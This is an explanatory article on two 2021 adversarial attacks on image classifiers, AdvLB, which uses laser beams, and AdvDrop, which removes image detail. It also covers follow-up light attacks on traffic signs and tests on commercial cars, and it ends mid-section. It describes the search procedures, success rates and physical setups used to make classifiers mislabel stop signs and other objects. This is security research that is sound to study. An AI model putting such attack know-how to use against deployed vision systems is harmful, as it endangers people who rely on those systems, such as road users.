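# Yuefeng Chen and Ranjie Duan's 2021 attacks on image classifiers with laser beams and removed detail

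## The two papers, their authors and the classifier they attacked

An image classifier is a program that names the thing in a photograph. In 2021 Ranjie Duan, Yuefeng Chen and colleagues at Alibaba Group, the Chinese technology company, and Swinburne University of Technology in Australia published two ways of making such a program fail on pictures that a person can still recognise. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) put a line of laser light across the object. Simulated beams from their method, AdvLB, changed the classifier's answer on 95.1% of the test photographs. In *AdvDrop*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed fine detail from the picture and succeeded on 97% to 100% of their test photographs, depending on how much detail they let the attack remove.

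Both papers are about which changes make a classifier mislabel an object that a person can still easily recognize. Researchers had studied this since 2013, mostly by computing a faint pattern that would fool the classifier and adding it to the pixels. A streak of light and a loss of detail are more like the changes that glare and file compression already make to pictures.

### From pixels to a label

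A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels square, the usual input size for the network in both papers, is 150,528 numbers. The classifier, a long formula with millions of adjustable constants, turns these numbers into one raw score for each class. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into confidence scores. The confidence in class j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k, where z_k is the raw score for class k. The class with the highest confidence becomes the label. Training runs through labelled photographs and adjusts each constant in the direction that raises confidence in the right answer.

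The confidence scores always add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "none of these" and must assign a picture of a road sign to some class, however a laser beam alters it. The formula is smooth nearly everywhere, so anyone who has the constants can work out, for each of the picture's 150,528 numbers, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the confidence in a given class. The list of these slopes is the gradient with respect to the picture, which an attacker can use. Training uses the gradient with respect to the constants.

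### Adversarial examples and how researchers count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still recognises it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs in 2013. The usual formal definition, which Duan, Mao and colleagues restate, has two conditions for an original picture x, an altered picture x′ and a classifier f. The top class f gives x′ must differ from the one it gives x, and the size of the difference between the pictures, ‖x′ − x‖, must not exceed a small limit ε.

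The size of a change to a picture can be measured in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Duan, Chen and colleagues set an L∞ limit of 4 for the rival attacks in their comparison, so no colour value moves by more than 4 steps out of 255, a change hardly anyone would notice.

The limit on pixel change is a rough stand-in for the human eye. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large L2 difference that nobody can see. A bright line across a sign changes thousands of pixel values by far more than any ordinary ε, but the sign stays readable. AdvLB therefore caps the width of the beam instead of pixel change, and AdvDrop caps the entries of a quantisation table, a list of rounding steps, one per frequency, that sets how coarsely an image's detail is stored.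 So a success rate from either paper cannot be compared directly with that of an attack under a pixel limit.

AdvDrop is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can compute the model's gradients, while AdvLB is a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Each request for the model's output on one image is called a query. Queries take up most of a black-box attacker's effort because, without a gradient, the attacker has to try a change, read the confidence, and try another. AdvLB's attacker gets an exact confidence score after every query, which is more than many deployed systems would reveal.

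A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. AdvLB is untargeted, and Duan, Chen and colleagues tested AdvDrop both ways. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, some of which are close to the right one. In the opening illustration of the AdvLB paper, a laser changes "trolleybus" to "amphibian" and "street sign" to "soap dispenser". "Amphibian" here means an amphibious vehicle, so the first error confuses two kinds of vehicle, while the second confuses unrelated objects. The attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack makes the model fail, counts both errors equally.

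The standard attack of the period, and the main point of comparison for AdvDrop, is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. It is a white-box method and runs in a loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the picture.
2. Move every colour value one small, fixed step in the direction that increases the error.
3. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
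4. Repeat.

The result is the original photograph plus something like faint noise. The same group proposed the best-known defence, adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated as it learns, so that it comes to resist them. Duan, Chen and colleagues call this "arguably one of the most effective" defences but note that it is slow, because every round of training has to wait for a fresh round of attacks. This trains the model on one kind of change, so experiments are needed to show whether it also resists quite different kinds.

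### Why light, and why removal

AdvLB uses a laser beam rather than a pattern added to the pixels because it has to work through a camera. An attacker in the street can alter the scene but not the picture's pixel values, and a change of 4 steps in 255 does not reliably survive a lens, a sensor and a shift of viewpoint. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio showed in 2016 that some adversarial pictures still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone, but later researchers found the effect hard to reproduce when angle and lighting varied. Physical attacks therefore came to use large, visible changes, such as patterned spectacle frames against face recognition, printed patches, stickers on road signs, and a T-shirt that hid its wearer from a person detector.

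Duan had already worked on this problem without Chen. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) accepted that the change would be large and tried to make it look ordinary. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures of another, to disguise the attack as stains, snow or tree bark. Their program minimised a sum of four terms, which served to match the chosen texture, keep the original content, smooth neighbouring pixels and, with an adjustable weight, fool the classifier.

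Their tests showed that PGD works much less well in print than as a digital attack. The digital attack worked with a limit of 16 steps in 255. Printed for a scene in which tree bark was to pass for a street sign, PGD needed 128 steps, half the full range, which made the pattern conspicuous. In another scene, with a logo on a sports jersey, it failed even at 128. The camouflaged versions worked in both scenes.

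To test whether the camouflage was convincing, Duan and colleagues showed attacked pictures to 130 people online and collected 1,953 judgements. Participants called the camouflaged pictures "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for digital PGD pictures and 19.0% for pictures with a printed-patch pattern. The study included only successful attacks and no unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show how people would have rated ordinary pictures. The difference between camouflage and patch is large enough to be meaningful without that comparison.

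Someone has to reach an object to attach a sticker, and even a well-disguised sticker then stays in plain view until a camera captures it. Light avoids both problems, and other groups had used it before AdvLB, the 2021 laser-beam attack. One group in 2018 fitted infrared LEDs to a cap to defeat face recognition, and two others, in 2019 and 2020, projected computed patterns of visible light onto faces. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022), which presents a later attack of the same family, places AdvLB in this line of work and describes light as more covert than print.

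The projector attacks first compute an image and then project it onto the target. Duan, Mao and colleagues instead used a straight laser beam in AdvLB, and the attacker can choose only its colour, position, angle, width and brightness. These are far fewer options than the 150,528 pixel values that PGD can adjust, so a high success rate is more surprising for AdvLB. The researchers concede that a beam in a photograph can be more noticeable than good camouflage, but they argue that the attack is stealthy because a laser can be on for an instant and leave nothing behind.

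AdvDrop builds on a 2019 finding by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that the faint patterns in adversarial examples can be real features that help a network classify images, although people find them meaningless. Duan, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if a network relies on features people do not notice, deleting those features from a clean picture should make the network worse at classifying it, while people can still easily tell what it shows. They point to cartoons, which people understand easily even with most of the detail gone.

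AdvDrop writes the older attacks as x′ = x + δ and its own as x′ = x − δ, but warns readers not to take the signs as arithmetic. Subtracting any attacked picture from its original leaves a grid of positive and negative differences, whichever method produced it. AdvDrop's method is instead restricted to rounding off, more coarsely, what the picture already holds. This approach also has a practical motive, because many defences work by removing added noise, and a picture with missing detail has no added noise to remove.

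### Who wrote the papers

Duan was a researcher at Swinburne and did the work for both papers during an internship at Alibaba. Chen, Xiaofeng Mao and Yuan He worked at Alibaba. A. K. Qin and Yun Yang, both of Swinburne, also co-wrote both papers. Shaokai Ye of EPFL in Switzerland co-wrote AdvLB, and Dantong Niu of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote AdvDrop. An Australian Research Council grant and Alibaba's research intern programme funded AdvDrop.

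Duan is first author of both papers. Chen is second of six authors on AdvDrop, which appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2021. On AdvLB, Chen is fifth of seven in the March 2021 preprint and fourth in the version published at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) that June. Neither paper specifies what each author contributed. The AdvLB code page credits Mao with the defence experiments but attributes no other work, and Duan's code page for AdvDrop has no such note. Chen's share therefore cannot be determined, and there is no basis for calling either attack Chen's invention or for ruling out that Chen played a large part in both.

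Chen and Duan went on working together. The entry *Ranjie Duan* in the bibliography database dblp lists joint papers on adversarial training and, from 2024, on getting language models to break their safety rules. *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba report on training a language model to answer risky questions constructively, lists Duan as co-first author and Chen among the advisers and domain experts.

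### ResNet50 and ImageNet

Both papers attack ResNet50, a 50-layer network whose design Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015. The test pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "king snake" and "space heater". AdvLB's main simulated test uses 1,000 of these photographs and AdvDrop's uses 2,000, chosen at random from those that ResNet50 classified correctly before any attack.

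That last condition is standard, and it keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes from inflating the success rate. Duan, Mao and colleagues report that their ResNet50 was 78.19% accurate on clean photographs, so it would have misclassified more than a fifth of an unfiltered sample without any attack. Chance in the choice of images matters little, since with 1,000 images a success rate of 95.1% has a sampling error of a little over one percentage point either way.

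A more serious limitation is that both papers test only one architecture, ResNet50. It was a sensible choice in 2021, because nearly every attack and defence of the time had results on it and many larger vision systems used it or a close relative as their first stage. Attacks often carry over from one network to another, but the rates vary a good deal and cannot be estimated from tests on ResNet50 alone. Networks with other designs, or with far more training data, might rely less on the features that a beam of light covers or that coarse rounding destroys, but they might equally have weaknesses of their own.

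ResNet50 also has a narrow task, which is to give one label to one still picture. A driving system has to find many objects in a moving scene, follow them from frame to frame and often check them against other sensors. ImageNet's classes include "street sign" but no stop sign. Duan, Mao and colleagues open their paper with a self-driving car and list object detection, which means finding and naming each object in a scene, as future work.

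## Simulated laser beams on stored photographs

Most of the evidence for AdvLB comes from simulation. A program draws a laser beam on a stored photograph and sends the result to ResNet50. This let Duan and colleagues try hundreds of beams on each of 1,000 photographs, far more than in their indoor and outdoor tests with real laser pointers.

### A beam as five numbers

Five numbers describe a simulated beam. The wavelength λ, between 380 and 750 nanometres (nm), sets its colour, from violet to deep red. The beam follows the straight line y = tan(r)·x + b, where the angle r sets the slope and the intercept b sets where the line meets the picture's edge. The width w is in pixels, and the intensity α sets the brightness. Each number has an allowed range, and the cap on width keeps the beam from hiding too much of the scene.

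A conversion function turns the wavelength into amounts of red, green and blue, and the program paints the line in that colour on an otherwise black layer. The beam fades along its length by the inverse-square law, which suits a bare bulb better than a laser because laser light hardly spreads. The program then adds each colour value in the layer to the matching value in the photograph and caps each total at 255.

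A yellow beam at full strength adds 255 to red and green and nothing to blue, so a brownish pixel with 120 for red, 90 for green and 60 for blue becomes 255, 255, 60. Every other pixel under that part of the beam also reaches 255 in red and green, so the detail in those two colours disappears and only the detail in blue survives. A faint beam tints the picture without removing this detail.

### The search for a bad beam

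AdvLB searches for the beam that minimizes the classifier's confidence in the true label. It adapts a simple black-box method that Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2019. The program starts from a random beam, picks one of the beam's five numbers and a step size at random, and tries moving that number up or down. If confidence in the true label falls, it keeps the change. It stops when another class has the highest confidence.

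In an example with invented numbers, ResNet50 has 0.90 confidence in "king snake" for a clean photograph, and a first random beam, green and tilted at 30 degrees, lowers this to 0.62. The program then tries changing the angle by 10 degrees in each direction. It rejects 40 degrees, which raises the confidence to 0.66, and keeps 20 degrees, which lowers it to 0.55. Next it changes the wavelength, and a shift from green to yellow lowers the confidence in "king snake" to 0.31. If the confidence in "corn" is now 0.34, the label has changed and the search ends.

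A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a beam that no single small change makes more harmful, even though a very different beam would fool the classifier. The attack therefore restarts from a new random beam, up to 200 times in the main test.

### Results with fitted beams

The search succeeded on 95.1% of the photographs and needed 834 queries on average. Restarting it raised the success rate, which was 72.8% with a single start, 89.6% with 50 starts and 92.2% with 100.

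These figures suggest that photographs differ a good deal in how easily a beam makes the classifier mislabel them. If every start had a 72.8% chance of success on every photograph, four starts would leave about one photograph in 200 with its correct label, but about one in ten still had its correct label after 50 starts.

It is less clear how much the step-by-step adjustment contributes. A search with 200 starts also tries 200 random beams, and Duan and colleagues do not report how often those beams would have succeeded without adjustment. Their printed pseudocode sets the confidence to beat before the first start and does not reset it for later starts. If the pseudocode is taken literally, a beam from a later start can move only if the move beats the best result of all earlier starts, so many restarts would each do little more than test one new random beam.

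Later attacks with simulated light needed fewer queries than AdvLB but succeeded less often. Hu and co-workers' *Adversarial Laser Spot* reports 75.8% success with 238 queries, using groups of randomly coloured spots. Hu, Shi and Li's *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) reports 84.4% with 190 queries, using 20 soft discs of coloured light. Both teams attacked ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs they chose themselves and quoted AdvLB's result without rerunning it, so the comparison is loose.

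Follow-up studies suggest that the weakness is not peculiar to ResNet50. Hu and colleagues ran their neon search against ten other classifiers and succeeded between 76% and 96% of the time. Like ResNet50, all ten are convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring patches of the picture. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), Zhao, Hu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a newer type of model that matches pictures with written descriptions. They searched for a half-transparent triangle of coloured light covering at most about 5% of a square picture. On 300 everyday photographs, the attack cut the accuracy of four CLIP models from between 93% and 98% to between 11% and 36%, though the search could use up to about 10,000 queries per photograph, many more than AdvLB's average.

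### Beams that nobody fitted to the picture

A fitted beam shows that at least one of a huge number of possible beams is harmful, but not whether harmful beams are common. Duan and colleagues provide better evidence on that question with tests that drew the same beam on every photograph, without any search.

The first test varied only the beam's colour, keeping it 20 pixels wide and at 45 degrees. The second used a violet beam, at 400 nm, and varied only its width. Even a beam one pixel wide seemed to fool the classifier on almost a third of the photographs.

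| Fixed beam | Reported success | Lowest possible rate if the sample included ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| 380 nm, 20 pixels wide | 34.0% | 15.6% |
| 480 nm, 20 pixels wide | 48.0% | 33.5% |
| 580 nm, 20 pixels wide | 58.9% | 47.5% |
| 680 nm, 20 pixels wide | 44.1% | 28.5% |
| 400 nm, 1 pixel wide | 30.8% | 11.5% |
| 400 nm, 40 pixels wide | 47.7% | 33.1% |

The last column adjusts for the possibility that some tests included photographs the classifier already got wrong. Duan and colleagues specify correctly classified photographs for the main test, but they describe the colour test's sample only as "1000 randomly collected images" and do not describe the width test's sample. If they did not filter these samples, the 21.8% of clean photographs that their ResNet50 misclassifies may count as successes for the beam. At 580 nm, the beam itself would then have caused errors on at least 37.1%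 of the photographs, out of the 78.2% that were classified correctly without it, or 47.5% of those. This matters most for the one-pixel beam, since ordinary errors could account for about two thirds of its successes.

For the colour test, Duan and colleagues fixed the beams' angle, position and width at values that "extensive experiments" had shown to be effective. In a further test on 100 correctly classified photographs, they varied the angle and intercept and found that success depended heavily on both. Beams through the centre, where the object usually is, were the most effective. A randomly placed beam would probably be less effective than those in the table.

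Colour is also hard to separate from brightness. A yellow beam at 580 nm raises both red and green, while a deep red one raises only red. The widely copied code that converts wavelengths to colours also dims them towards both ends of the visible range. The yellow beam therefore adds much more light than the violet beam at 380 nm, which may partly explain why it did better.

The most important missing experiment would replace the beam with a plain opaque stripe of the same size and position. A bright beam wipes out some of the detail beneath it, and covering part of an object harms classifiers even when no light is involved. Cen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification*, measured this on ImageNet by pasting cut-out objects over photographs, without searching for harmful positions. Objects covering 10% of the picture cut ResNet50's accuracy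 from 74.7% to 51.5% at random positions and to 46.1% at the centre.

The 20-pixel beams covered roughly half as much of the picture. If their sample was unfiltered, they lowered accuracy by between 12 and 37 points, and only the yellow beam clearly did more harm than an ordinary object covering part of the picture. If the sample was filtered, three of the four colours did more harm than the pasted objects. Either way, we can't tell how much of AdvLB's effect comes from light and how much from covering, because the two papers used different shapes and photographs.

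An earlier experiment shows why such controls are worth running. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) shone a projector at toy figures and compared a pattern found by search with a randomly placed coloured square and plain white light. For a toy aeroplane, white light alone lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 1.000 to 0.151. The random square lowered it to 0.113 and the searched pattern to 0.133, so searching did no better than random placement. Four of the ten toys kept their correct labels under every kind of light. The classifier was small and had only ten classes, which limits the comparison with ResNet50.

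Even if covering part of the picture explains most of the damage, the results can still count as evidence of brittleness, because brittleness is judged by comparison with people. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, found that some kinds of covering reduce classifiers' accuracy far more than people's. The gap was especially large for convolutional networks and for objects seen through the holes in a fence or between leaves. Duan and colleagues did not ask anyone to label their beam pictures. People would probably still recognize a snake or a radio with a narrow streak across it, but the paper's only support for this is example pictures.

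The fixed beams therefore support the moderate claim that one well-placed streak, the same for every picture and drawn without querying the model, changes ResNet50's classification of a substantial share of photographs, about half at 580 nm. The 95.1% figure is the chance that an attacker who can query the model repeatedly and see its exact confidence scores will find a beam that causes a given picture to be misclassified.

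### Two kinds of wrong label

Duan and colleagues sorted the wrong labels roughly into two kinds. In one kind, the colour of the beam combines with the object to form a new cue. A hedgehog under a 400 nm beam was labelled "cardoon", a thistle-like plant whose spiny heads and violet flowers resemble the hedgehog's spines and the beam's colour. A king snake under a yellow beam was labelled "corn", a loggerhead turtle under a blue one "jellyfish", and a radio under a red one "space heater".

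In the other kind of error, the beam resembles a class, and the classifier predicts that class instead of the object's. To measure this, Duan and colleagues added beams to ImageNet photographs and recorded which class had the largest increase in predictions, both as the top answer and among the top five.

| Wavelength of the beam | Largest gain as top answer | Largest gain among the top five |
|---|---|---|
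| 380–470 nm | Feather boa, 0.10% to 2.20% | Feather boa, 0.32% to 8.76% |
| 470–560 nm | Tennis ball, 0.10% to 2.46% | Spotlight, 0.64% to 7.98% |
| 560–650 nm | Rapeseed, 0.13% to 1.94% | Candle, 0.19% to 6.21% |
| 650–740 nm | Volcano, 0.11% to 2.14% | Goldfish, 0.26% to 6.63% |

Duan and colleagues give two different wavelengths for the candle result. In the table, they list the rise from 0.19% to 6.21% under 560–650 nm, but in the text they attribute it to a beam at 380 nm. The table is more likely to be right, because 560–650 nm covers yellow to red, the colors of a flame, and the feather boa has the largest gain at the violet end.

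The increases are large in relative terms. On an evenly mixed set of clean photographs, each of the 1,000 classes would receive about 0.1% of the answers, so the feather boa's share grew 22-fold, to about 2%. But if these beams fooled ResNet50 about as often as the fixed ones, the feather boa, which gained the most, accounts for only about one error in twenty. Other lookalike classes must have gained too, but the paper gives no total for them. It also doesn't count errors like the hedgehog's or give a rule for deciding which kind an error is.

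The follow-up attacks support the idea that added light can resemble a class. In *Adversarial Laser Spot*, "hair slide" was among the most common wrong labels, and Hu and co-workers found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of hair slides contain shiny plastic crystals that look like the spots. The neon discs often produced the labels "shower curtain" and "mosquito net". ImageNet has no class for a beam or a spot of light, so the classifier assigns the class that looks most like it.

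Duan and colleagues also used class activation mapping, which colours a photograph by how much each region contributed to a chosen label. When they placed a beam in a corner, away from the object, the maps showed a shift towards features of "bubble" and "volcano", and the classifier's top answers were wrong. The beam covered little or none of the object, so these errors are hard to explain by the object being hidden. The pictures were few and selected, so they cannot show how common such errors are.

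### Training with random beams

If ResNet50 makes these mistakes because its training photographs contained few beams of light, training it on photographs with beams should reduce them. Duan and colleagues trained a new ResNet50, giving each training photograph a 50% chance of receiving a random simulated beam. They then ran the full AdvLB search against it.

| | Ordinary training | Training with random beams |
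|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 78.19% | 78.40% |
| AdvLB success rate | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| Average queries | 834 | 2,576 |

Against the retrained network, the attack needed about three times as many queries and still succeeded on more than three quarters of the photographs. Accuracy on clean pictures rose by 0.21 points, a change that repeating the same training could easily produce. The result does suggest that the protection did not reduce ordinary accuracy, whereas adversarial training against pixel attacks usually does. Duan and colleagues propose that training with beams makes the network less prone to the confusions they had described. They do not report which wrong labels the retrained network gave, so this explanation remains untested.

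Training protects the network only partly because it uses different beams from the attack. A random beam is often harmless, and even the fixed beams in the colour test left 41% to 66% of photographs correctly labelled. Training therefore makes the network more resistant to typical beams, while the attack searches for the rare beam that still fools it on a particular picture.

Hu and colleagues retrained ResNet50 on 1.35 million pictures with simulated neon light in 27 colours. The retrained network was more than 90% accurate on most of the colours when they didn't search for an arrangement of light that would fool it. But when they did search, the attack still succeeded 70.7% of the time, down from 84.4%, and needed an average of 354 queries, up from 190.

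True adversarial training would search for the worst beam for each photograph during training. Duan and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs. At 834 queries for each of the half that receive a beam, one pass through the collection would take more than 500 million extra runs of the network, and training needs many passes. The number of queries would also grow as the network improved and harmful beams became harder to find. Drawing five or ten random beams for each photograph and training on the most harmful one would take less computation, but the paper does not test this.

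## Tests with real light and real cameras

A real laser beam, unlike a simulated one, must be visible to a camera on an uneven surface, and nobody can aim it to the exact pixel. Duan and colleagues therefore tested AdvLB with real laser pointers, first indoors and then outdoors.

### Laser pointers and a phone camera

The indoor test used a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign on a black background, three handheld 5-milliwatt laser pointers (blue, green and red) and a Google Pixel 4 phone. Duan and colleagues photographed each object and ran the same search as in their simulations on that photograph, fixing the beam's colour to match a pointer. They then reproduced the resulting beam with the pointer and photographed the object again. ResNet50 mislabelled the object every time.

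The search had finished before anyone switched on the laser, so the test mainly checks whether the simulation predicts what a camera will record. The simulation did this quite well. ResNet50's top three answers were similar for the real and simulated pictures, with small differences for the red pointer, whose beam was less sharp and harder to photograph. The paper does not report how many pictures the 100% figure covers. Three objects and three pointers make nine pairings, so the number may be small.

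The only outdoor target was a stop sign. A person holding a laser pointer cannot reproduce an exact line, so the researchers ran the search on rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph to find a range of beam angles that worked. The success rate was 77.43%, but they do not report the number of photographs, the distances, the viewing angles or the light levels.

If 77.43% is a simple share of photographs, the smallest number of photographs that gives it after rounding is 226, with 175 successes. That would be a respectable sample, although repeated pictures of one sign are much weaker evidence than the same number of pictures of different signs.

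### Errors that the laser did not cause

Classifiers often mislabel objects without any attack, and an untargeted test can count these errors as successes. An awkward angle or a cluttered background can cause them. Duan and colleagues raise this problem and chose the black background to reduce it. The problem affects targeted tests much less, because an accidental error rarely produces the label the attacker chose in advance.

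The indoor test is partly protected in the same way, because random noise would be unlikely to produce the answers that the simulation had predicted. The outdoor test needed a separate control, a count of the errors in photographs of the sign taken from the same places with the laser off, but the paper does not report one.

How much this omission matters depends on how often ResNet50 mislabelled the plain outdoor photographs. If it mislabelled 20% of them, the laser caused errors on at least 57 of every 80 photographs that the classifier would otherwise have got right, or 72%. If it mislabelled half, that minimum falls to 55%. A high rate of ordinary errors is plausible, since the closest label available for a stop sign was "street sign". Photographs with the beam in a random position would also have shown whether the search mattered or any bright streak would have worked.

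Duan and colleagues open their paper with a fatal Tesla crash that they attribute to glare, and they introduce the outdoor test by arguing that a self-driving car could have a fatal accident if it failed to recognise a stop sign even briefly. Their tests were narrower, using a general ImageNet classifier and still photos from a phone. They concede that their method is "still limited in attacking in a dynamic environment" and leave moving scenes to future work.

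### Later light attacks and the copied yardstick

Two later papers use AdvLB's results as a baseline. In simulation, the laser spots in *Adversarial Laser Spot* and Hu and colleagues' neon discs needed fewer queries than AdvLB but succeeded less often. Using only green spots narrowed the gap, raising the laser-spot attack's success rate from 75.8% to 87.7% with an average of 143 queries. Both teams then tested real light on a road sign.

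| | AdvLB | Laser Spot | Neon Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor success | 100%, number of pictures not given | 100% of 25 | 100% of 36 |
| Outdoor success, head-on | Not given | 80.56% | 100% |
| Outdoor success at 30° | Not given | 77.78% | 100% |
| Outdoor success at 45° | Not given | 41.67% | 33.3% |
| Outdoor success overall | 77.43%, number of pictures not given | 66.7% of 108 (calculated) | 81.82% of 132 |

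Here too, both teams copied AdvLB's published figures and put an empty-set symbol wherever the original paper had no number. One team copied a figure slightly wrong, as 77.40%. Hu and colleagues write that attacks from various angles are "not feasible for AdvLB", but the empty cells are not evidence of that, because nobody had tried those attacks.

*Adversarial Laser Spot* likewise calls its attack significantly more robust than AdvLB in the physical world. Its percentages are consistent with 36 photographs at each angle, which makes its head-on result 29 successes out of 36. That is about one more success than AdvLB's rate would give, but its rate over all three angles is lower than AdvLB's. The mix of angles in AdvLB's test is unknown, so the figures don't show which attack is more robust.

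These results show how much an overall success rate depends on where the camera stood. All 24 of the neon attack's outdoor failures must have come at 45 degrees, since it never failed at the other two angles. Its 81.82% success rate would have been lower if more of the photographs had been taken at 45 degrees.

Daylight may also limit the attack. According to a later paper, *Adversarial Laser Spot*, earlier light attacks usually work in dim conditions at night and are "completely disabled" in a well-lit daytime scene. This is plausible, because a laser pointer adds little to the light a sunlit sign already reflects, and Duan and colleagues recommend AdvLB for studying vision in poor light. But *Adversarial Laser Spot* presents no daylight test of AdvLB to confirm the claim.

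Missing controls also make some of the laser-spot study's results hard to interpret. The team tested seven other classifiers on the outdoor photographs that had fooled ResNet50. DenseNet and AlexNet mislabelled every photograph, which might mean that the attack transfers perfectly to them or that they could not recognise this sign even without the laser. Inception v3, another convolutional network, mislabelled 3 of 29 head-on photographs but 12 of 15 taken at 45 degrees. The angle alone could account for much of that increase. Photographs taken from the same positions without the laser spot would have settled both questions.

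### Moving scenes

In *Embodied Laser Attack*, Sun, Huang and Wei (2024) reran AdvLB on moving scenes. They recorded drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, past a stop sign and speed-limit signs for 30, 60 and 90. They had trained their own classifiers on traffic signs, and these made no errors on the test frames before the attack, so ordinary mistakes could not be counted as successful attacks.

Their own attack changes the beam as the car moves. A roadside camera tracks the car, a small network estimates how the sign looks from the driver's side, and a program trained by trial and error picks a new beam. The table gives the share of frames on which each attack fooled Inception v3.

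| Sign | AdvLB | Embodied Laser Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7% | 60% |
| 60 | 1% | 33% |
| 90 | 15% | 76% |
| Stop | 6% | 40% |

AdvLB was also slow. Its search took 7 to 19 seconds on average, depending on the sign, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers roughly 100 to 260 metres in that time. The newer attack took about 0.2 seconds or less.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdvLB. Sun and colleagues confined its beam to the sign, whereas the original simulations let it cross the whole picture. Confining the beam is arguably more realistic, since a laser in clear air is visible mainly where it lands. The researchers also gave neither attack any feedback from the classifier during the attack. AdvLB's search depends on such feedback, while their own program had already been trained using Inception v3. The low figures therefore show that AdvLB does not transfer to a passing car without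 such feedback, but not how it would perform with live access to the car's confidence scores, which an outsider would be unlikely to have.

Sun and colleagues also searched for one fixed beam that would work across many views of the same sign, which is closer to a laser that someone sets up once and leaves alone. In tests on two classifiers not used in training, the fixed beam fooled ResNet101 on 1% of stop sign frames and DenseNet121 on 0%, compared with 39% and 16% for the adaptive attack. A beam has so few adjustable properties that perhaps no single setting works from every distance and angle.

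They also tested beams chosen at random, the control missing from AdvLB's outdoor test. Random beams succeeded on 0% to 13% of frames, compared with 39% to 65% for the trained program, so the choice of beam clearly mattered in this setting. The small set of possible answers also mattered. The classifier most often mistook the 30 sign for a 70, an error that a car could act on, unlike mistaking a street sign for a soap dispenser.

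For safety reasons, the researchers did not use a real vehicle. One person carried a camera towards a stop sign that another person held. The researchers then applied the attack to the recorded videos, so no real laser lit the sign. Each video lasted five seconds and had 100 frames. The attack fooled the classifier on 44% to 68% of frames, with the highest rate at night.

### Printed attacks on commercial cars

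Those correctly read frames matter a great deal if a car stores what it has seen, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that many cars do. They borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024 for the broadest test so far of academic sign attacks on commercial vehicles. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs, with one recognising both.

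The study covered three published attacks that use printed patterns to stop a system from detecting a sign. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. They computed each pattern against two publicly available detectors and tried it on the cars, whose software they could not inspect. They tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign three times, at 5 miles an hour on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They also drove past unaltered signs, which every car recognised every time.

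Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar academic models. Those published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work on a car. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was used in one of the two successful combinations.

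Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. They had stored the sign and its position, and they cleared the record only after passing that position.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign is p^m. AdvLB's outdoor success rate of 77.43% would fall to 60% over two moments and 28% over five. Real successes tend to cluster, so the drop could be smaller. Storage helps an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear, because one success is enough. If the chance of success is 20% at each moment,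 the chance of at least one success in five independent moments is 67%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to their outdoor measurements of the three attacks, each tested on the academic models it was designed for. Average success per frame fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for one attack, from 47.5% to 5.2% for another and from 87.1% to 45.1% for the third. The premise of AdvLB's outdoor test, that a momentary failure to recognise a stop sign could be fatal, therefore does not hold for a car that has already stored the sign.

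Storage can't fully explain the low success rate on the road, though. The one car that did not store stop signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Differences between the academic detectors and the cars' own software probably also matter, but the manufacturers do not publish that software.

The study did not test any light attacks, and it took place on bright afternoons, when a laser pointer would have worked poorly. It also left out attacks that turn one sign into another, which are closer to what AdvLB does. Wang and colleagues note that the outcome of those attacks would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. Their result is still the best available indication of how far success on an academic model carries over to a car. It gives good reason to doubt that a 77.43% success rate on ResNet50 is much of a guide to how the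 attack would perform against a commercial vehicle.

### Vision-language and robot models

Researchers have since tested light attacks on models that connect pictures with language or with a robot's movements. These models are newer than ResNet50, but none is a current frontier model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

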